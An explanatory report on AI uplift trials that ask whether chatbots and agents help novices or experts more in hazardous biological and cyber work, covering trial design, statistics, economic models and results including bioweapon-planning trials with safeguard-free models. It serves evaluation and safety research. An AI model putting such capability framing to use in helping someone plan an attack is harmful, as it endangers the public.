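# Does AI Assistance Help Novices or Experts More in Hazardous Technical Work?

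## Novices, experts and how a gain is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions, write computer code and advise on laboratory work. They could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and researchers, governments and AI companies have been running experiments to measure how much difference that help makes. Much depends on who receives it. A model might bring untrained people close to professional ability, or it might do little for them and a great deal for people who already know the field.

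Levelling means that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, while amplification means that AI widens it because skilled people gain more. Levelling would enable many more people to do hazardous work at all. Amplification would add few people and would mainly increase the abilities of a small group who are already capable. The answer also affects whom to test, since a company that tested its models only on beginners would never see amplification.

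### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than similar people do with their usual resources, normally the internet. Researchers usually estimate it with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to two groups and set both the same task. One group gets an AI model, and the other (the control group) gets the internet but no AI. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar, so the difference in their results is an estimate of how much the model helped.

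*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, prefers the term "treatment effect" to "uplift", because access to AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such trials, keeps "uplift" but calls it a misnomer for much the same reason.

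A measured gain is relative to what the control group had. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its advantage over autocomplete. Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that control participants can turn to a commercial chatbot after hours. Either would tend to improve the control group's results and shrink the measured gain.

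Comparing people's scores with the model to their own earlier scores without it cannot replace a control group, because people also improve with time and practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, has this problem in one of its two comparisons. The study had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which specialists then graded on paper. Some participants planned for a day without the model and revised with it on a second day. Nobody revised without it, so the effect of the model on the second day cannot be separated from the effect of four more hours of work. The other comparison, between people who planned from scratch with the model and people who did so with a search engine, does not have this problem.

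The gain may also depend on the kind of AI people get. A chatbot advises the person doing the work, so the user's own skill can limit the result. That skill may hardly count with an agent, which carries out the task itself over many steps while the person may do little more than set the goal. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 people that ended in January 2026, tested what AI access did for attackers below expert level. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe the gain in RAND's earlier human trial as statistically insignificant, but conclude that the AI of April 2026 puts offensive cyber abilities within much wider reach, even for people without special expertise. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third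 condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell real collaboration from a person passing on the model's answer.

### Who counts as a novice or an expert

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field tested, but studies apply the term differently. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited two groups of biology novices, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written questions and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and Python experience for coding tasks. Gupta and colleagues looked for people with at least one college-level course in a relevant subject (except in the nuclear field) and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*,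 used ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials. In computer security, a novice may be a working programmer who is new to breaking into systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, grades security tasks by the experience they typically require, from under a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert.

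A result for Python programmers is therefore weak evidence about philosophy graduates. People also differ in elicitation, the skill of getting a model's best help by asking well and following up. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had already worked on testing language models, so they were beginners in biology but not in using the models.

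An expert is someone with advanced training or professional experience in the field tested. Experts may be specialists in the exact subject or scientists from a nearby field, and the two groups may need quite different things from a model. Gupta and colleagues, for example, let people grade plans if they were well advanced in a doctorate in the relevant domain, and only preferred that the doctorate be in the right sub-discipline.

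Experts also have different roles in different studies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they answered questions without AI, in 15 to 30 minutes each, and their scores served as a baseline. Novices with AI beat that baseline on three of the four tests that had one. The experts were not tested with the same models, so the study doesn't show how much AI would have improved their scores.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded experts. They argue that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. Giving the experts their own control group would prevent this, since the comparison would subtract whatever they could already do. Their stronger reason is that company safety policies focus mostly on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which cannot be tested in a trial of experts. However, a study designed around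 this question cannot measure amplification.

Much of what separates experts from novices is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from each other. Written tests capture little of it, so Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish a gain in knowledge from "real uplift", where an untrained person becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently.

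### Ratio and difference

In a hypothetical example, 2% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 10% complete it with AI, while the rates for experts are 40% and 70%. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and the percentage-point gain is the rate with AI minus the rate without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Percentage-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
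| Novices | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |
| Experts | 40% | 70% | 1.75 | 30 |
| Gap between them | 38 points | 60 points | | |

Novices gained far more than experts when the gain is measured as a ratio, which makes AI appear to narrow the gap between them. But the difference between scores with and without AI was almost four times as large for experts, so the gap grew by 22 points and AI amplified the experts' advantage.

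Published decision rules also differ in whether they use the ratio or the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues use the ratio as their main measure because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare tasks that are scored differently. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, and only the invented novices reach it. Gupta and colleagues require a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of the scale. For success rates, that means at least 10 percentage points, so the experts' 30-point gain would be large enough but the novices' 8-point gain would not.

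Experts who start at a 40% success rate cannot exceed a ratio of 2.5 even if all of them succeed with AI, so they could never match the novices' 5. Experts gain more if failures are counted instead, because their failure rate halves while the novices' falls by about a twelfth, from 98% to 90%. The ratio is also unstable when success rates are very low. If no one in the control group succeeds, it is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable when the task is truly impossible without AI, but in a small trial a single lucky success in the AI group could produce an infinite ratio.

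The difference in success rates gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, which is closer to what people usually mean by a gap. The ratio is more useful for judging how much the model changed a given group's chances of success. Either figure alone can mislead, so readers also need the underlying success rates.

Some studies report an odds ratio, which compares odds (successes divided by failures) rather than success rates. Whenever AI helps, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

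### A larger gain, expert level and the ability to do harm

The invented novices had the larger ratio, but nine in ten of them still failed. With AI they succeed a quarter as often as experts do without it. Novices can therefore gain more than experts without reaching expert level, and neither comparison settles whether a person can now do harm. If a harmful project needs someone who succeeds at this task more than half the time, AI has raised the experts above that rate and left the novices far below it. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the novices now qualify too, and the experts already did without AI.

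This matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Gupta and colleagues test several conditions separately, and in their results expert-level instruction did not reliably lead to better plans. Specialists judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in at least 19% of AI-assisted plans in every field. In the chemical field the figure was 69%, yet those plans showed no material gain over plans made with a search engine. Only the radiological plans showed such a gain. The model was a pre-release version, and Amazon reports that later safeguards brought it below the thresholds.

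### Floors, ceilings and small samples

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds with or without help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole workflow, so a difference between the groups would be hard to detect. A ceiling effect occurs when people do so well without AI that it can't improve their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues encountered this when most of their control participants completed the task with some help from staff. They advise choosing tasks that few or no control participants can finish.

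Ceiling and floor effects can distort a comparison between novices and experts. Experts who already succeed 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so an easy task makes AI appear to narrow the gap. A task too hard for any novice makes AI appear to widen the gap, or to give novices no help at all.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on their success rate without AI. If the invented trial had 50 people in each group, one novice would succeed without AI and five would succeed with it. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.2, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which the experts' 20 and 35 successes would easily meet.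 For an 80% chance of detecting each gain, the trial would need roughly 140 novices per group but only about 42 experts. With 50 people per group, it could easily find a significant gain for experts and none for novices, even though the novices' success rate was five times higher with AI.

Real trials are often about this size or smaller. The median study discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants, and Romero-Severson and colleagues compared two groups of five people. Detecting whether one group gained more than another takes even more people. In an example from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a study large enough to detect a moderate overall effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts.

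A non-significant result therefore does not show that AI had no effect. For the novices in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval (the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about minus 1 to plus 17 points. That range includes both no gain and a gain twice as large as the one observed. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who report no gain to run an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

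Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical standard should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect, because early false positives set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the usual 0.05 threshold and require 95% power, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their argument seems stronger for decisions about releasing a model, though their approach would require much larger trials than most so far.

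For any task, the evidence could point to levelling, amplification, or no material gain for either group. Concluding that neither group gains materially requires confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out a gain that would matter. Distinguishing levelling from amplification requires comparing four groups on the same task: novices with AI, novices without it, experts with AI, and experts without it. The answer may also differ between tasks. For example, the same model could close the gap between novices and experts on a written examination but leave it unchanged in laboratory work.

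## Why assistance might favour either group

Most technical work requires several skills, and an AI model may supply only some of them. If it supplies a skill that experts have and novices lack, it substitutes for expertise and the gap between them narrows. But if its output is useful only to someone who can question, check and apply it, it complements expertise and experts gain more. A model can do both within one task, so which group gains more depends on which skills it supplies and how well.

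### Substitutes and complements

Earlier technologies had both effects. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them the problem-solving. Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, software took over harder parts, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking. Their pay fell from about $14 to $12, while their number grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Many more people then drove taxis, for lower wages.

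In hazardous work, the equivalent of a growing workforce is more people being able to do the task at all, and how many can depends on the hardest step that AI leaves to them. Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must perform every remaining task, but a group planning an attack could divide the steps among its members.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) show in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* how a tool can complement skill. In their basic model, a worker improves a product in rounds. She spots a possible improvement in each round with probability γ and stops when she fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected total is γM/(1 − γ). A worker who spots the next improvement half the time can expect M in total, while one who spots it nine times in ten can expect 9M. A tool that doubles M therefore adds M for the first worker and 9M for the second,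 even though both totals double.

The tool also replaces skill at carrying out improvements, which helps less skilled people most. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality may fall at first, while the tool mainly replaces this skill, and rise later as differences in judgment matter more. They also consider the skill of knowing what to do with an answer. For example, a doctor who cannot choose a treatment gains nothing from a more accurate diagnosis.

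### Productivity compression

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, prove a result about levelling and use it to explain why AI helped less skilled staff most in a customer-service study. They divide each skill into a decision part (working out what to do) and an action part (doing it). In programming, the decision part is solving the problem and the action part is writing the code. Each part has an error rate that varies randomly around the worker's average. The job succeeds if the combined error is no higher than a set threshold.

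Let P₁ and P₂ be the chances that a less skilled and a more skilled worker succeed alone, and P₁′ and P₂′ their chances with AI. Productivity compression is the amount by which AI shrinks the gap:

PC = |P₂ − P₁| − |P₂′ − P₁′|

A positive value means levelling in percentage points, and a negative value means amplification. The theorem guarantees a large positive value under these assumptions:

- The two workers are equally good at decisions and differ only in action.
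- The AI is worse than both of them at decisions, so each worker keeps the decisions and uses the AI for actions only where it is better.
- Random errors in different parts of the job are independent.
- The less skilled worker alone falls clearly short of the required standard. The more skilled worker alone clearly meets it, and so does the less skilled worker when the AI handles the actions.

PC is then at least 1 − 2θ, where θ is a small probability that sets how wide the "clear" margins must be. If θ is 0.05, the less skilled worker succeeds at most 5% of the time alone and at least 95% of the time with AI. The more skilled worker already succeeds at least 95% of the time alone, so AI removes at least 90 points of the gap.

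The assumption of equal decision ability matters most, because it rules out the differences that could produce amplification. An invented case without randomness shows what happens when the assumption holds. A job's error is the average of its decision error and its action error, and the job succeeds if this average is at most 25%. Both workers have a decision error of 20%, but the novice has an action error of 50% and the expert 20%. The AI has a decision error of 50% and an action error of 10%. Alone, the novice fails with an average of 35% and the expert succeeds with 20%. If both make their own decisions and use the AI for the action, both average 15% and succeed, so the gap disappears.

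If the novice's decision error is 45% instead, the novice's error with AI is 27.5%, which is still too high to succeed, so the gap remains. Lowering the permitted error to 18% makes the job harder. The expert then fails alone, with an error of 20%, but succeeds with AI, with an error of 15%, while the novice fails with or without it. In this case AI creates a gap, and PC is −1.

Even a small difference in decision ability can matter in a job that averages over many skills, because random errors tend to cancel out, making the chance of success change abruptly near a threshold. When Celis and colleagues raised a worker's decision ability by about 4% in a simulated job with 20 skills, the chance of success rose from 20% to 80%. Errors with a common cause, such as fatigue, make the change more gradual. In a simulation of a programmer's job, the same improvement required raising decision ability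 by 0.44 instead of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, when some errors shared a cause.

The theorem also assumes that people know which parts of the work to give to the AI. In one simulation by Celis and colleagues, a user overrated the AI's ability by 14%, which made the pair's chance of success 20 percentage points lower than that of the better partner working alone.

### Asking and checking

If knowing what to ask a model and when to distrust it comes with expertise in the field, experts gain most. But it may be a separate skill that some novices have and some experts lack. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students taught themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others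 could use anything except a language model.

The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final examination, against 48% for the other group. Students' skill at prompting a model and filtering its answers predicted how much they gained from AI, while their grades and prior knowledge did not significantly predict it. Novices gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill at prompting and filtering.

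These results are suggestive at best. Students counted as "advanced" if they answered at least 8 of 15 questions correctly on a first test, so the study provides little evidence about professional experts. Twenty students dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which may have distorted the comparison. It is also unclear how the key skill was measured, because the paper lists a self-rating in one place and refers to observed behaviour in another.

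Anand and Idan also gave some novices a list of topics to study in a set order. These novices averaged 45%, against 38% for novices who used ChatGPT without the list, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The list seemed to help students with weak AI skills most. An extra hour of study per day made no difference. If a short guide can replace some of the skill of questioning an AI, lacking that skill may be a fairly weak barrier, and newer models that need less careful prompting would weaken it further.

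Checking seems harder to separate from expertise, because someone who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like has to trust the model or try the answer out. Trying it out is easy when feedback is quick and clear, as when a program runs or crashes, but much harder when a failure appears days later and has many possible causes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that AI's usefulness depended more on how ambiguous a task was than on how complex it was. In some trials with ambiguous or judgment-based tasks, the gap between stronger and weaker performers persisted or widened.

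### A task in four steps

In an invented example, a task requires knowledge, planning, execution and checking, and a failure at any step ruins the attempt. A novice's chances of getting each step right are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. If the steps are independent, the novice's chance of completing the task is the product of these, 0.0054, or about 1 in 185. An expert whose chances are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a 0.518 chance of completing it.

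The table shows what happens as AI takes over the steps in order and performs each with a 0.9 chance of success.

| Steps the AI performs | Novice | Expert | Gap in points | Expert's rate divided by novice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 51.8% | 51.3 | 96 |
| Knowledge | 2.4% | 58.3% | 55.9 | 24 |
| Knowledge and planning | 7.3% | 65.6% | 58.3 | 9 |
| Knowledge, planning and execution | 21.9% | 65.6% | 43.7 | 3 |
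| All four | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0 | 1 |

When AI helps with knowledge and planning, the novice's chance of success rises 13.5-fold and the expert's only 1.27-fold, but the novice gains about 7 percentage points and the expert about 14. The help therefore narrows the gap between them as a ratio but widens it in percentage points. If an AI agent performs all four steps, the novice and the expert have the same chance of success.

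AI help with the last step benefits the novice far more than help with the first. Help with knowledge alone adds about 2 points, while handing over checking when AI already does everything else adds 44. Economists call this an O-ring structure, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task in this kind of production changes the value of automating the others. A trial of a model that helps with only some steps could therefore find little benefit for novices shortly before a slightly more capable model produces a large one.

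The gap between experts and novices depends on the quality of the help as well as the number of steps it covers. Suppose that AI handles only knowledge and planning, with a 0.8 chance of success at each. The expert is already that good and gains nothing, while the novice's overall chance of success rises to 5.8%, so the gap narrows to 46 percentage points. Once the AI is better than the expert, both benefit, but each further improvement helps the expert more because the expert is better at execution and checking. The gap is 58 points when the AI's chance of success at each step is 0.9, and 72 points when its help is perfect.

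Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, derive the same reversal in a model with two tasks. When AI automates one task, the gap between weaker and stronger workers first narrows, then widens as the AI overtakes the stronger workers. When it automates both tasks well enough, the gap disappears. A finding that one AI system narrows the gap may therefore not hold for its successor.

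This reversal requires one group to be better at every task. Benzell and Myers also consider workers with different strengths, for whom the effect depends on which task AI automates. A biologist who cannot program and a programmer who knows no biology are each a novice at part of a computational biology project. Which of them gains more depends on whether the model writes code or explains biology.

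### Retries, learning and teams

The four-step example allows only one attempt. If people can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success when they get one, AI help with knowledge and planning raises the novice's chance of at least one success from 5% to 53%. The expert's chance was already 99.9%. The gap therefore falls from 95 percentage points to 47, whereas the same help widened it on a single attempt. Cheap and quick attempts thus favour the novice, but scarce materials or a risk of detection would limit this benefit.

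Retries help less when errors are correlated. An agent that misunderstands a task may make a bad plan, carry it out and then miss the problem when it checks the result. If its four steps always succeeded or failed together, it would complete 90% of tasks instead of 66%, but retrying a failed task would be useless if the misunderstanding persisted.

The example also assumes that each person's abilities stay fixed, but novices may learn from a model and from their own failures. Anyone who gives some steps to AI also has more time for the rest. A novice can also recruit someone with good laboratory skills instead of learning those skills, in which case the barrier becomes finding a willing partner.

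### Digital and physical work

The four-step example implies that AI will narrow the gap between novices and experts on digital tasks once agents can finish them, because an agent can perform every step on a computer. Until then, AI may widen the gap in percentage points even on digital tasks. The gap should narrow less on physical tasks, because a person still has to carry them out. If AI did everything except execution, the novice would succeed 22% of the time and the expert 66%. This assumes the novice has a 0.3 chance of carrying out the work successfully. If that chance were 0.8, the novice would succeed 58% of the time and most of the gap would disappear, which is why the dispute over tacit knowledge matters so much.

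*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the first half of this prediction. It tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks that require both biology and software expertise. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three, though agents did less well on a task that required new reasoning than on those that drew on published knowledge. However, the benchmark tests only what agents can do. For levelling to occur, novices must also be able to direct the agents and use the results.

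The benefit of AI may also depend on how the steps it can do are arranged within a task. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of dependent steps and find that AI saves more when the steps it can do are next to each other. Giving AI a step that a person does better can even be worthwhile if AI is already doing the steps around it. AI can often do digital work from start to finish, while laboratory work repeatedly requires a person at the bench.

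Agents will not necessarily make experts and novices equally successful, because experts may be able to fix some of the agents' failures. If an expert could find and repair half of the failures of the hypothetical four-step agent, the expert would succeed 83% of the time and the novice 66%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) presents an economic model in which AI that only assists people tends to benefit the least knowledgeable most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. The model describes a labour market, where AI agents can compete with less knowledgeable workers. Someone misusing an agent isn't competing for a wage, so the result only partly applies to misuse. An expert could still direct many agents at once and concentrate on the problems the agents cannot solve.

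### Agents and biological design tools

Biosecurity researchers used to separate two risks from AI. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to hazardous knowledge. Specialised biological models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, took skill to use and would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous pathogens.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black on the website of the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that agents are blurring this division. An agent that can write code and complete long tasks can operate the specialised tools itself. Less experienced people could then use tools they could not run alone, and experts could test and refine many more designs.

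An AI agent can favour novices in one part of the work and experts in another. It helps novices more with operating the software, because it replaces a skill they lack. It also lets both groups test more designs, which makes rare successes more likely. If one design in a thousand were useful, ten designs would give about a 1% chance of finding at least one, and a thousand would give about 63%. This favours experts, because novices would find it harder to choose a worthwhile goal or recognise a promising result. Both would still need physical tests to confirm what works, so laboratory capacity would limit the benefit. Righetti and colleagues note that automated laboratories may eventually loosen that limit.

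The evidence that AI widens access to technical work is stronger than the evidence about whether novices or experts gain more from it. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of language models operating protein-design tools, suggests that leading models can reduce the expertise needed for significant portions of a design workflow. It does not compare how people at different skill levels perform with and without AI, leaving that to future research.

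## Written biology trials with novices

Written biology tests give AI its best chance to make up for a novice's lack of expertise, because they leave out the physical work that AI cannot do. Zhang and colleagues ran the most varied trial of this kind. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. With AI, the novices were much more accurate and outscored experts on some tests, but they often did worse than the models they were using.

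### Two groups and eight sets of tasks

Over two months, the ten novices who answered written questions alternated between answering with AI and answering with only the internet. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. All participants reported their own backgrounds, and one participant's notes mention past wet-lab work, so some may not have been complete beginners.

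With AI, participants could use several leading mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Without it, they used web search with AI summaries turned off. They had up to 90 minutes for each question in four of the eight sets, four to six hours in two others, five hours for a coding task and 13 hours for a virology design task.

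The odds ratio for the overall gain in accuracy was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The table gives the main scores. A dash marks a score that Zhang and colleagues did not collect or showed only in a chart.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
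| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
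| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

AI raised scores on the Virology Capabilities Test by 23 percentage points, a ratio of 5.4. This is above the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect. The coding task showed the largest gain in points, but only 15 people attempted it. AI also helped significantly with a second ABC-Bench task, but everyone in both groups scored zero on a third.

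Long-Form Virology was the exception, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants received the key scientific paper for this task at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, since people no longer had to find the information. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from helping people find the right source. But this task had only 15 participants, and its instructions accidentally left out a required part of the answer, so the result is weak evidence that AI didn't help.

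The main gain over internet search is too large for these problems to explain fully, but its exact size is less certain. Participants knew when they were working without AI, which may have lowered their expectations and effort. Most of those answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist with a hard question.

### The comparison with experts

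Novices with AI beat the experts on three tests, and Zhang and colleagues give exact scores for two of them. The novices led by 5.5 points in virology and by about 10 on the pathogen test. The experts led by about 7 points in molecular biology.

The virology result is impressive because the test is hard even for specialists. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own areas, as Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That score can understate how much of the material experts know, because each question lists 4 to 10 statements and an answer earns credit only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones.

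This scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose every question had five statements and a person judged each one independently with the same accuracy. The experts, who got 22% of the questions fully right, would then have judged about 74% of the statements correctly. The novices with AI, who got 28% of the questions fully right, would have judged about 77% of the statements correctly, and the novices without AI only about 55%. On this simplified picture, AI took novices from near the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above the experts' level.

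The lead is also small for the number of questions, at about three out of 60 in virology and four out of 40 on the pathogen test. If each question had one answer from a novice with AI, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of the novices' scores would be about 6 and 8 points. Either lead, taken alone, could therefore be due to chance. The gains over novices without AI were much larger, at 23 and 31 points.

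The experts also had less time, at most 30 minutes per question compared with up to 90 for the novices. Scores for novices without AI barely changed as they worked, but extra time might have helped people who understood the questions. Experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

If experts had also used AI, they might have outscored the novices again. An expert who copied the model's answers on the molecular biology test would have scored about 49%, far above both the unaided experts and the novices with AI, and one who also caught some of the model's mistakes would have scored higher. But novices could have copied the same answers, which would have removed most of the gap. The study shows only that AI can bring novices to about the level of unaided experts on some written tests.

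### Why models alone often did better

A model working alone scored almost twice as high as novices with AI on the molecular biology test and led them by 18 points on LAB-Bench. Novices with AI roughly matched the average model on the pathogen test and beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the result on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that people add most on open-ended questions. But the result may instead reflect the fact that a few participants found questions from that exam posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early. This part of the trial also had only 18 questions.

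Part of the models' lead may come from how they were compared. Researchers can pick out the best model after marking the answers, but a novice choosing among several models doesn't know which one is best. The researchers also gave the models standard instructions to identify every correct statement. Participants had to give that instruction themselves, and one complained that a model had looked for the best answers instead of all the correct ones.

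The participants' notes on how they had worked suggest another explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label these notes. About 81% of participants with AI had asked a model directly for an answer at some point, but 83% had also checked a model's output, and 52% had expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

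Checking a model's answers can lower a person's score when the person is much less accurate than the model. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A novice who replaces 40 of its answers at random, and gets 5% of those questions right, ends up with 32 correct answers on average. The replacements help only if the novice can tell which answers are wrong, and that usually takes knowledge a novice lacks.

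This evidence about behaviour is fairly weak. The link between deference and better scores is a correlation, so it may partly reflect which questions people found easy. The labelling also looks unreliable, because it recorded refusals by a language model for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no language model to use. The finding that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards also calls for caution, because it is based on the absence of any sign of difficulty in their notes, and people may not have mentioned it.

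People did not seem to know what had helped them most. They most often chose explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. But the notes showed a large increase in corrections of major errors and no significant change in people's own explanations or research. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may account for more of the gain, though the confidence interval for the increase in corrections ran from 6 to 67 percentage points.

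A trial of novice uplift therefore measures both what a model can do and how well participants use it. Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that "model capability alone does not determine risk". A low score could rise with the same model if participants learned when to trust it, or just copied its answers.

Models have also improved a great deal. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model released to a limited group in June 2026, reports that the model alone scored about 54% in virology and 60% in molecular biology. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. A novice who copied its answers would score about twice as high as the novices with AI did in the 2025 experiment, assuming the questions were equally hard and the model did not refuse to answer them.

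AI companies sometimes test only the model, without novices. Anthropic used Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons as a stand-in for those of an "uplifted novice". Claude Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of them, below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, this method probably overstates what novices of the time achieved in practice. It is a better guide to what they could achieve if they relied completely on the model.

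### Writing plans and protocols

In early 2025, before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, and others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic repeated the exercise for the two Claude 4 models released in May 2025, with groups of 8 to 10 people. The consultancy Deloitte graded all the plans. Anthropic calls the participants novices but gives little detail about their backgrounds.

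| Trial | Internet only | With Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 |

One Anthropic employee scored 91% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but every plan in that round contained at least one mistake that would have made it fail. Anthropic reports that every participant in the Claude 4 trial also made such critical errors. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that participants using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them than the control group.

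The trials contributed to Anthropic's decisions about safeguards. Anthropic required stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that might significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. It judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. It kept the lower level of protection for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but applied Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

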